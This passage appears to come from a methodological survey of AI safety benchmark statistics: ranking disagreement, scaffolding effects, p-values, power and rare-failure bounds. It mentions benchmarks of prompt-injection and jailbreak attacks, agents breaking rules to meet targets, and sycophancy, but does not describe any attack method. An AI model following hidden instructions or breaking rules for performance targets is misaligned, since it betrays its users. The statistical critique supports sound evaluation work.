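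Correlations between benchmarks can also be misleading when calculated from few models. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and recognising safe records in R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

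In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 newer models on four benchmarks: AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo (another test of hidden instructions) and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. They found no evidence that the benchmarks agreed on how to rank the models. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings, was 0.10 (p = 0.94).

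This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds. On InjecAgent, 10 of the 12 models tied at zero successful attacks, so one of the four rankings barely distinguished the models. On AgentHarm, 10 of the 11 models with results scored between 0.04 and 0.20 on only 50 tasks.

Some reversals were still too large to dismiss. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo, where 40% of attacks on it succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules least often on ODCV-Bench, in 12% of runs, but every AgentDojo attack on it succeeded.

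Rankings agreed far better when the behaviour stayed the same. AgentDojo runs its attacks in several simulated workplaces, such as a bank and a travel agency. Across the four that most models completed, tau between the rankings was 0.76 to 0.92. A model can be good at refusing harmful tasks and bad at ignoring hidden instructions, so different rankings don't make either benchmark wrong. Using only one benchmark amounts to giving one dimension all the weight. A weight test can explore that choice only if the composite includes both behaviours.

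### The scaffolding study

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, studied how safety scores change when software called a scaffold organises a model's work. Six models answered the same questions in four ways:

- directly, with no scaffold
- with ReAct, which lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools such as a calculator
- with a critic, a second copy of the model that reviews the first answer
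- with map-reduce, which has the model split a question into parts, answer them separately and combine the results

The questions came from BBQ, TruthfulQA, a test of sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses), and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench that tests whether models refuse the right requests. After removing faulty records, Gringras analysed 60,112 replies.

On average, 75.9% of direct replies were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. The table shows the five models with results on all four benchmarks. Each overall map-reduce figure is the model's direct score plus its published change.

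| Safe replies | Overall, direct | Overall, map-reduce | Sycophancy, direct | Sycophancy, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% | 11.0% | 29.8% |

Map-reduce reverses four of the ten pairs in the overall ranking (tau = 0.2), moving Llama 4 from last place to second. It reverses three pairs in the sycophancy ranking (tau = 0.4).

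Some of this change comes from the test rather than the models. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. Gringras restored the options in a test with 200 questions per model, which recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4.

Answer format can change the ranking even when no scaffold drops the answer options. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% when the questions were multiple-choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% when the models wrote their own answers. An AI judge graded the written answers and a fixed rule graded the multiple-choice ones, so grading may explain part of the difference.

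### How reliable is a composite across benchmarks?

Gringras also estimated whether a model's average score would hold up on other benchmarks and scaffolds. The measure was the generalisability coefficient, G, which is the share of variance in the models' average scores that comes from stable differences between them. With b benchmarks and s scaffolds, the formula is:

G = V / (V + V₁/b + V₂/s + V₃/(b × s))

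Here V is the variance due to stable differences between models. V₁ is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, V₂ is the same for scaffolds, and V₃ is the remaining variance. A benchmark that is harder for every model by the same amount doesn't lower G, because it doesn't change the models' order.

In an invented example of the calculation, with two benchmarks and no scaffolds, Model A scores 0.90 and 0.70, B scores 0.80 and 0.80, and C scores 0.70 and 0.60.

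1. Average each model's scores, which gives 0.80, 0.80 and 0.65. The variance of these averages is 0.0075.
2. Predict each score by adding the model's average to the benchmark's average and subtracting the overall average. A's predicted score on the first benchmark is 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.85, which is 0.05 too low.
3. Square the six prediction errors, add them up and divide by (3 − 1) × (2 − 1). The errors are 0.05 in size for A and B and zero for C, so the result is 0.01/2 = 0.005. This is V₁.
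4. Divide V₁ by the two benchmarks to get 0.0025, and subtract that from 0.0075. This leaves 0.005 for V.
5. Divide V by the variance of the averages. G is 0.005/0.0075 = 0.67.

The subtraction in step 4 can produce a negative number, which analysts replace with zero. This happened in the first version of the scaffolding paper (March 2026), where V came out at −0.00034, so G was 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about that version, Gringras concluded that reporting scores separately was "a mathematical necessity", at least for these benchmarks.

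Gringras later revised the estimate of G to 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, because the sycophancy results for Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing them left Gemini 3 Pro without a sycophancy score, so the new calculation uses five models instead of six. G is still 0.00 with the faulty records included. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 with a method that can handle Gemini's missing score.

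#### What the wide interval allows

Gringras calculated the interval with a bootstrap. Each of the 10,000 draws picked five models at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and G was recalculated for each draw. With so few models, repeating or omitting one can change G a lot. G was above 0.70 in 18.4% of the draws, so the data are compatible with both a useless composite and a fairly good one. Every draw used the same four benchmarks, so the interval doesn't reflect the uncertainty from having so few benchmarks.

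Gringras argues that a composite this uncertain is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. This is reasonable if the developer has to show that the score is reliable. But the study doesn't show that safety composites in general are unreliable, and the original estimate of zero is less certain than it looks.

More benchmarks should raise G. Gringras projects a G of 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, though the first version of the paper projected zero for the same design. If nearly all the error comes from differences between benchmarks, a G of 0.8 would require nearly 50 benchmarks.

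G also treats the four benchmarks as a sample from a larger pool. A value of 0.25 means that averages from two different sets of benchmarks and scaffolds would correlate at about 0.25. Such a low value is a serious problem for a claim about safety in general. It matters less to a developer who cares only about these four behaviours, because a model's unusual strength on one benchmark is then part of what the composite should measure.

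### Are these effects larger than those of reweighting?

The scaffolding study allows a direct comparison because the same five models' scores can be reweighted. Its overall scores weight each benchmark by its number of questions. For Claude Opus 4.6, 85.2% of all 2,617 replies and 84.5% of the 2,117 multiple-choice replies were safe. The other 500 replies are from the refusal benchmark, so its score must be (2,617 × 0.852 − 2,117 × 0.845)/500 = 88%. Similar calculations give about 82% for Llama 4, 78% for Mistral, 66% for DeepSeek and 55% for GPT-5.2.

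| Change from the direct overall ranking | Pairs reversed, out of 10 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each benchmark | 1 | 0.8 |
| Map-reduce scaffold, same weights | 4 | 0.2 |
| All the weight on the refusal benchmark | 5 | 0.0 |

Adding the map-reduce scaffold therefore has a much larger effect than a mild weight change, and almost as large an effect as the most extreme weight change in the table. These calculations are approximate and cover five models. The other two scaffolds changed the average scores far less.

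Comparisons between studies are weaker. Averaged over pairs of alternatives, tau was 0.89 between judge prompts and 0.455 between aiXamine's weight profiles. But aiXamine's 15 models had overall scores within 7 points of each other, while the harmful rates of the six models in the judge study differed by up to 37 points under a single prompt. Rewording the judge might therefore reorder the aiXamine models as often as changing the weights does.

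The other results use measures with no direct counterpart in the weight tests. The share of settings in *SafetyRepro* resembles a flip probability, but it covers hand-picked settings rather than random draws. A span of nine rank positions depends on the number of models and test conditions. Kendall's W and G summarise several rankings, and neither gives the probability that a particular pair of models will swap.

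### Do clear differences survive?

One defense of safety rankings, which the evidence partly supports, is that most of these reversals involve models with similar scores and that large differences persist. DeepSeek V3 came last under every judge prompt, although its measured harmful rate nearly tripled. In the crossed evaluation of prompts and scorers, Gemma-2 always ranked among the three safest of the 13 models, and two models modified to stop them refusing requests always ranked among the four least safe. Claude Opus 4.6 kept first place among the five models in the scaffolding study even though map-reduce lowered its score by 15.5 points.

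Almost any of these judges or prompt sets would probably work for a regulator who only wants to identify models that comply with most harmful requests. A ranking is less useful to a buyer choosing between two carefully trained models, because their scores may be so close that changing the judge reverses their order. The modified models also make the test easy, since their developers removed the behaviour that the benchmarks measure.

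The reply is much weaker when the benchmarks test different behaviours. Grok 4.20 went from least safe to safest between agent benchmarks, and Llama-3.1-8B went from first to second-to-last. These differences were among the largest in the data, and they reversed because refusing a harmful request and ignoring a hidden instruction are different skills.

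## Testing whether two models differ when samples are small

Even with the same weights, judge and settings, a new batch of conversations would give every model a slightly different score. Murali and colleagues report that the ChildSafe composites differ significantly for every pair of models, with p-values below 0.001 in the first version of the paper and below 0.01 in the revised one. But the published confidence intervals suggest much weaker evidence of a difference between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

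### A p-value for GPT-5 against Claude

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally safe. It is not the probability that they are equally safe. If p = 0.01, equally safe models would produce a difference at least this large in one test out of 100.

The revised paper gives GPT-5 a composite of 0.777 ± 0.016 and Claude 0.762 ± 0.018, with 95% confidence intervals. These numbers are enough for a rough test:

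1. Divide each half-width by 1.96, the number of standard errors on each side of a 95% interval. The standard errors are 0.0082 for GPT-5 and 0.0092 for Claude.
2. Combine them into the standard error of the difference, √(0.0082² + 0.0092²) = 0.0123.
3. Divide the lead by this number. The result, called z, is 0.015/0.0123 = 1.22.
4. Look up how often a normal variable falls at least 1.22 standard errors from zero in either direction. The answer is p = 0.22.

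Two equally safe models would therefore show a gap this large in more than a fifth of tests. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.009 to 0.039, so it includes a small lead for Claude. The formulas are standard in other sciences, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets them out for language model evaluations.

The intervals for the two models overlap, but overlap alone doesn't rule out a significant difference. The intervals would overlap with any lead below 0.034, while a lead of 0.024 would be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

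GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is much more secure, at 0.057 or about 4.5 standard errors. Claude's lead over Gemini is also clear, with p around 0.003. Gemini's lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 is unclear, with p between 0.11 and 0.15 depending on how the paper rounds DeepSeek's composite. ChildSafe therefore separates the top two models from the bottom two, but it doesn't establish the order within either pair unless a paired test gives much stronger evidence.

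### How much a paired test could help

A paired test compares two models on matched conversations. The tester subtracts Claude's score from GPT-5's in each pair of conversations, then tests whether the average difference is zero. The subtraction removes any difficulty the scenario poses for both models. Murali and colleagues report "pairwise t-tests", but this only means they tested each pair of models, and they don't say whether they matched the conversations.

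The standard error of a paired difference depends on ρ, the correlation between the two models' scores:

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the difference between GPT-5 and Claude falls from 0.0123 to 0.0087, and p falls from 0.22 to about 0.085. The correlation would have to be about 0.78 for p to reach 0.01. With the printed standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.09 and 75 conversations per model, it would have to be 0.84 for p to reach 0.01, and about 0.92 for p to fall below 0.001, as the first version claimed.

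Correlations that high seem unlikely here because the simulated child responds to what the model has just said, so two conversations that start from the same prompt can be quite different by the third of their five turns. Some correlation is still likely because the models face the same ages and scenarios, so the paired test is the right one to run. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra data. Murali and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the correlation or the score for each conversation.

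### Power

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. If GPT-5's true lead is 0.015, an unpaired test with 75 conversations per model has only about a 20% chance of reaching p = 0.05. The number of conversations each model needs is:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × Var(difference)/δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 0.05, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. In an unpaired test, Var(difference) is the sum of the two models' variances. Detecting a difference of 0.015 between GPT-5 and Claude therefore takes 7.85 × (0.07² + 0.09²)/0.015², or about 450 conversations per model. A paired test would need about 235 if the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5. With 75 conversations per model and no pairing, ChildSafe could detect a difference of about 0.037 or more with 80% power.

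In one example, Miller calculates that it takes 969 questions to detect a difference of 0.03, which supports the advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The example assumes two models with variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, so the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, but Miller uses 1/9. The corrected answer is about 730 questions.

Low power also distorts statistically significant results. In the unpaired ChildSafe test, only a lead of 0.024 or more gives p below 0.05. If the true lead is 0.015, every significant result in GPT-5's favour overstates that lead by at least 60%.

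Tests of rare failures need far more data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight well-known safety suites to detect a halving of the harm rate, from 1% to 0.5%. Power is 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts), 22.6% for AdvBench (520) and only 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100). Reaching 80% power with a one-sided test would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Half of the suites have enough power when the starting rate is 8%, so a benchmark large enough to compare models that fail often can be much too small to compare models that rarely fail.

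### What counts as one observation

All these calculations depend on the number of independent observations, which is hard to establish for ChildSafe. The first version of the paper describes 75 conversations for each of four models, but it also describes three conversations for each combination of five scenario categories and four age groups, which makes 60 per model. The revised version's total of 1,200 conversations would make 300 per model.

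The confidence intervals fit the smaller numbers better. Dividing the standard deviation by the standard error and squaring gives about 74 conversations for GPT-5 and 96 for Claude. With 300, GPT-5's interval would be ±0.008, half its published width. The 1,200 conversations may be the 1,200 "model responses" that the first version mentions, since 60 five-turn conversations with each of four models would produce exactly that many replies. If there were only 75 conversations per model rather than 300, the standard errors for single dimensions would also be twice as large. GPT-5's score for boundary respect, for example, would have a standard error of 0.036 rather than 0.018.

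#### Turns in one conversation

Counting turns instead of conversations makes a difference look more certain than it is. A model that has misjudged a child's age in the second turn will probably still misjudge it in the third, so the third turn adds less information than a new conversation would. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. With five turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 375 turns from 75 conversations provide about as much information as 170 independent turns.

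*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) tested whether measures such as changes in wording were associated with labels for manipulative behaviour in 202 conversations between people and language models. Of 65 associations that looked significant when every turn counted as an independent observation, 30 were no longer significant after a correction for dependence between turns.

The size of that effect depends on the data. Four people produced all the conversations, and one of them contributed 79% of the turns. On three public collections of dialogue, the correction overturned at most 5.3% of findings. Resampling whole conversations is a safe default because it makes little difference when the turns are nearly independent.

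#### Conversations that share a prompt

Separate conversations can also be related if they share a prompt. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares models on ten prompts, with at least 240 replies to each prompt from every model. The paper treats replies to a single prompt as independent draws. For the overall comparison, it uses a paired t-test on ten differences, one per prompt, because ten prompts "are not 2,460 independent observations". Thousands of replies can give a precise estimate of how a model behaves on those ten prompts, but they provide little information about how it behaves on others.

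Related questions can greatly increase the error. In Miller's analysis of Anthropic models, accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared samples of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score between samples was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates.

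ChildSafe has three conversations for each combination of age group and scenario category. If those three also share a prompt and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2 and the standard errors rise by 41%. The unpaired p-value for GPT-5 and Claude would then be about 0.39. A comparison limited to these exact prompts can treat them as fixed and skip this adjustment, but a parent presumably wants to know how the models compare on other prompts too.

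Resampling whole groups is less reliable when there are few groups. Qiu found that nominal 95% intervals from this method covered the true score in 85% of samples with ten templates. On a coding benchmark, coverage fell to 53% when the tasks came from two repositories and to zero when they came from one, because a sample from one repository can't show how much repositories differ. To correct for this, Qiu estimates the correlation within groups from earlier results, then multiplies the interval's width by the square root of the design effect.

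### Tests for very small samples

With few pairs, some tests can't produce a small p-value. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the paired differences by absolute size, then adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the models are equally safe, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs, and the same model scores higher in every pair in only two of them. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625.

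This limit would apply to a tester who averaged ChildSafe's scores within each of the five scenario categories. Even if GPT-5 beat Claude by a wide margin in every category, the exact test's p-value would stay above 0.05. With the four age groups as pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125. A p-value below 0.01 requires at least eight pairs. A paired t-test can give a smaller p-value with five pairs, but it assumes that the differences are roughly normal, and five differences are too few to check that.

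When each result is either safe or unsafe, a paired test uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. Suppose model A alone fails on seven of 400 prompts and model B alone fails on one. If the models are equally safe, each of the eight disagreements is equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to one is 18/256, or about 0.07. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluations, uses this exact calculation when there are fewer than ten disagreements. For more complicated scores, it randomly swaps the two models' labels on each example and counts how often the swapped data give a larger difference than the real data.

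Miller's formulas assume enough independent questions for the central limit theorem (CLT) to make averages close to normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this assumption on simulated benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, which use a better approximation for proportions, or Bayesian intervals. Both avoid the zero-width interval that the usual formula gives when a model never fails.

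This is a smaller problem for ChildSafe's composites. Each is an average of nine scores on a continuous scale, and the average of 75 such composites should be approximately normally distributed. Using a t distribution instead of a normal one raises the multiplier from 1.96 to only about 1.99, which matters much less than whether the conversations are independent.

### Fifty-four comparisons

Each additional test is another chance of a false positive. If all four ChildSafe models were equally safe, at least one of the six pairs would still differ significantly at the 0.05 level in about 20% of studies. Comparing the six pairs on each of the nine dimensions requires 54 tests, which would produce 2.7 false positives on average.

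The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 54 tests the threshold is 0.05/54, or about 0.0009. Holm's method also limits the chance of any false positive to 5% but finds more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/54, the next smallest with 0.05/53, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

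*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two fine-tuning methods on four models, so its corrected threshold is 0.05/4 = 0.0125. In one experiment, the p-values for resistance to jailbreaks were 0.022, below 0.001, 0.059 and 0.014. Three of the four are below 0.05, but only one is below the corrected threshold. The same table includes a second measure and a second experiment, for 16 tests in all. Correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.003.

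In unpaired tests on ChildSafe's scores, with 75 conversations per model, 31 of the 54 differences are significant at the 0.05 level, and 22 remain significant after the Bonferroni correction. GPT-5 and Claude differ significantly on only one dimension, emotional safety, where GPT-5 leads by 0.04. Claude also leads by 0.04 on privacy protection, but that difference is not significant (p is about 0.25) because privacy scores vary far more between conversations. Their standard deviations for the two models are 0.24 and 0.18, compared with 0.08 and 0.05 for emotional safety.

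The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the tests share data, as these do. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) includes it among the corrections that researchers use out of familiarity even though their comparisons are strongly dependent. A developer can avoid most of the problem by choosing one main comparison before running the test.

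### Why the top score is usually too high

Choosing the model with the highest score favours models that were lucky in the sample, so the winner's score tends to overstate its safety. Economists call this the winner's curse. If GPT-5 and Claude were equally safe, sampling error in ChildSafe would still make their composite scores differ by about 0.010 on average, compared with the observed gap of 0.015. The winner's score would be about 0.005 too high on average.

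Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this bias for 14 leaderboards. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a random set of tasks, with repeats allowed, that is smaller than the full benchmark. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, they draw 268.
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks and record how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the excess.
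4. Multiply the average by the square root of the share of tasks drawn, because the full benchmark has less noise than the smaller draws. Subtract the result from the top score.

Drawing fewer tasks makes the random variation large compared with the small gaps between the leading models. Different models among those nearly tied then come first in different draws, and the order they happened to have in the original data matters less.

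The corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The largest was on a test of instruction following with only 50 tasks, where the top 19 of the 81 models were statistically hard to tell apart. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, the estimated bias was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 new records set there in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues picked each winner using half of the tasks and rescored it on the other half. The winning scores were off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. None of the 14 leaderboards measures safety, but the bias comes from ranking noisy scores, whatever they measure. Like the standard error, the bias halves when the number of tasks quadruples.

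### Running the same test again

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are. It classified each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, got different verdicts across the 20 runs.

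At a temperature of 0.7, which ChildSafe used for the models it tested, the verdict changed across five seeds for 11% to 20% of prompts. At a temperature of zero, where the output should hardly vary, the verdict still changed for 5% to 12%. Some of those changes came from the judge rather than the model.

Averages are much more stable than single verdicts. Even if the verdict on a fifth of the 876 prompts were a coin toss, the overall rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only about 0.75 percentage points. The usual standard error already includes this randomness, because it is part of the variation between conversations. Repeating each prompt reduces only the random part of that variation. In an example from Miller where question difficulty varies widely, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, while asking twice as many questions cuts it by half.

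Repeat runs matter more for a small set of prompts. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) audited models with eight Norwegian scenarios, using one model to play the user and another to judge the conversation. For models with their safety training intact, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Using nine of the ten runs reduced the gap to 0.9 points. Gautam and colleagues conclude that scores stabilise "within roughly one point" by ten runs.

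This conclusion is too optimistic. Leaving out one of ten runs always moves the average by one ninth of that run's distance from it, however noisy the runs are, so a distance of 8.3 points gives a shift of 0.9. If the runs vary roughly normally, the ten-run average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 5. The paper bases its model-selection advice on differences of 5 to 20 points, so the smaller ones could easily be noise.

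#### Judge errors

More runs don't remove a judge's bias. ChildSafe's judge, GPT-4o, comes from the same company as GPT-5, and language model judges are known to favour longer replies, confident replies and replies they wrote themselves. If GPT-4o overrated GPT-5 by 0.015 relative to Claude, that would explain the whole lead, and a larger sample would make the lead look more statistically significant. Arawjo found in simulations that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many numeric measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge and human graders agreed almost perfectly.

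Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's scores using a smaller set of human grades:

corrected average = average judge score + average of (human grade − judge score) on the conversations people graded

Suppose people grade 25 conversations from each model and find that the judge's scores are on average 0.01 too high for GPT-5 and correct for Claude. Correcting for this reduces GPT-5's lead from 0.015 to 0.005. The human grades have their own sampling error, which the interval must also account for. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human grades.

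### Resampling conversations and weights together

Sampling error can also change the result of a weight test considerably. For example, Claude's 6% chance of overtaking GPT-5 under flat Dirichlet weights depends on its 0.04 lead on privacy. With 75 conversations per model, the 95% interval for that lead runs from −0.03 to 0.11. If the true lead is zero or below, GPT-5 stays ahead whatever the weights. If it is 0.11 and the other scores are right, Claude passes GPT-5 in 30% of draws.

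A tester with the score for each conversation can vary the conversations and the weights in one simulation:

1. Match the conversations across models by age group and prompt.
2. Within each age group, draw matched conversations at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original data. Use the same draw for every model. If several conversations share a prompt, keep them together.
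3. Average each model's scores by dimension and age group.
4. Draw a set of weights with one of the methods used in a weight perturbation test.
5. Calculate the composites, rank the models and record each lead.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 10,000 times.
7. Run the simulation again with only the conversations varying, then with only the weights varying.

Resampling isn't possible without ChildSafe's individual conversations, so the table below uses a normal approximation. It takes the leads from the averaged weights and assumes unmatched conversations and noise of ±0.1 drawn separately for each age group.

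| | GPT-5 and Claude | Gemini and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 0.0135 | 0.0186 |
| Standard deviation from conversations | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Standard deviation from weights | 0.0024 | 0.011 |
| Order reverses, weights varied | under 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Order reverses, conversations varied | 14% | 9% |
| Order reverses, both varied | 14% | 15% |

The full ranking stays the same in about 73% of these combined draws, compared with about 95% when only the weights vary. If all age groups share the same weight noise, the ranking stays the same in just under two thirds of draws.

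For GPT-5 and Claude, sampling error is about five times as large as the weight noise, so with 300 conversations per model and the same lead, the share of reversals would fall from 14% to about 2%. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the two sources are similar in size. Quadrupling the conversations would reduce reversals only from 15% to about 8%, and no number of conversations would bring them below 4.6%. Someone choosing between those two models has to decide how much privacy matters relative to content.

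When bootstrapping a design like ChildSafe's, a tester might resample within each combination of age group and scenario category to keep the mix constant. But with only three conversations in each combination, the resampled averages vary too little, so the standard error comes out about 18% too small. Multiplying it by √(3/2) corrects this. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, whose standard error has an exact formula, but allows it for complicated estimates such as this one.

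The combined percentage also depends on how far the tester lets the weights move. Doubling the weight noise to ±0.2 would raise the reversals for Gemini and DeepSeek from 15% to about 24%. Papers should therefore publish the results for conversations alone and weights alone alongside the combined figure.

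## Rare failures and claims that models are equally safe

In the first version of the ChildSafe paper, Murali and colleagues report no low-safety conversations for GPT-5. The shares for the other models were 2% for Claude Sonnet 4, 4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-5 could still have unsafe conversations with children, because a model that fails in one conversation out of 100 has a 47% chance of getting through 75 conversations without a failure.

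### How much a clean record rules out

If a model fails in a share p of conversations, and the conversations are independent, its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives a simpler version. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers have long recommended such bounds for complications that have not yet occurred, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes.

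For 75 conversations, the exact bound is 3.9% and the approximation is 4%. GPT-5 had no low-safety conversations in its 75, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 3,900 per 100,000. Some software gives an upper bound of 4.8% because it computes a two-sided interval with 2.5% in each tail.

The number of conversations per model is uncertain. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 4.9% with 60 conversations and 1.0% with 300. The published shares fit 300 best, although the confidence intervals do not. Out of 300, shares of 2%, 4% and 6% would be 6, 12 and 18 conversations, whereas no whole number out of 75 rounds to 2% or 6%. The failure count is also based on composite scores, which can hide a serious privacy leak.

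The table shows how often a model would complete a test with no failures at various true failure rates. The larger test sizes are those of AdvBench and a subset of SafetyBench, and most of the figures for those sizes come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

| True failure rate | 75 conversations | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
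| 1% | 47% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 81% |

An AdvBench run with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%. Such a run is 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. For GPT-5's 75 conversations, a result with no failures would be only about 1.5 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%.

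Putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate takes far less data than comparing two models. If a model has no failures on 299 prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is below 1%, while detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% takes thousands of prompts per model.

The bound also depends on what the tester counts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful replies to four of 328 prompts, with five replies sampled per prompt. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful reply. Users receive single replies, but readers can't calculate the rate per reply because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Related prompts also raise the bound. A design effect of 2 would raise GPT-5's from 3.9% to roughly 8%. The bound covers only conversations like those in the test.

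### Comparing small numbers of failures

Fisher's exact test compares failure counts without assuming that they are roughly normal. Suppose model A has no failures in 75 conversations and model B has five. If the two models are equally safe, the five failures are a random selection from the 150 conversations. The chance that all five belong to B is:

75/150 × 74/149 × 73/148 × 72/147 × 71/146 = 0.029

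A two-sided test also counts the equally likely outcome that all five failures came from A, which gives a p-value of 0.058. With six failures, the p-value falls to 0.028. A single conversation can therefore change whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level, and an AI judge could easily misclassify one conversation.

If each model had 75 conversations, DeepSeek's 6% would be four or five of them, and its difference from GPT-5's 0% would not be significant (p = 0.12 or 0.058). If each had 300, the counts would be 18 and 0, and p would be below 0.0001. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of conversations as well as the percentages, so a benchmark should publish counts.

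In *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, reviewers found safety failures in six of 72 replies in one experimental condition and one of 72 in the baseline condition. The exact p-value is 0.116, or 0.579 after correction for multiple comparisons. *PresenceBench* treats the result as a hypothesis to test and doesn't claim that the condition is harmful or harmless. The interval for the difference, from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, supports this caution.

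### Why the average is easier to measure

A benchmark can measure a model's average score precisely but provide almost no information about its rate of severe failures. With 75 conversations, GPT-5's composite score of 0.777 has a standard error of about 0.008, or 1% of its value. With the same number of conversations, a failure rate of 1% would have a standard error of 1.15 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself.

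When failures are rare, the standard error of the measured failure rate, divided by the rate itself, is roughly 1 over the square root of the expected number of failures. A standard error of a tenth of the rate therefore requires about 100 expected failures, or about 10,000 conversations if the failure rate is 1%.

Rare failures also hardly affect the average. If 1 in 100 of GPT-5's conversations scored 0.10 instead of 0.777, its average would fall by 0.007. That is less than one standard error, so nobody could detect the change in the composite, even if every one of those conversations harmed a child.

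### Testing the same prompt many times

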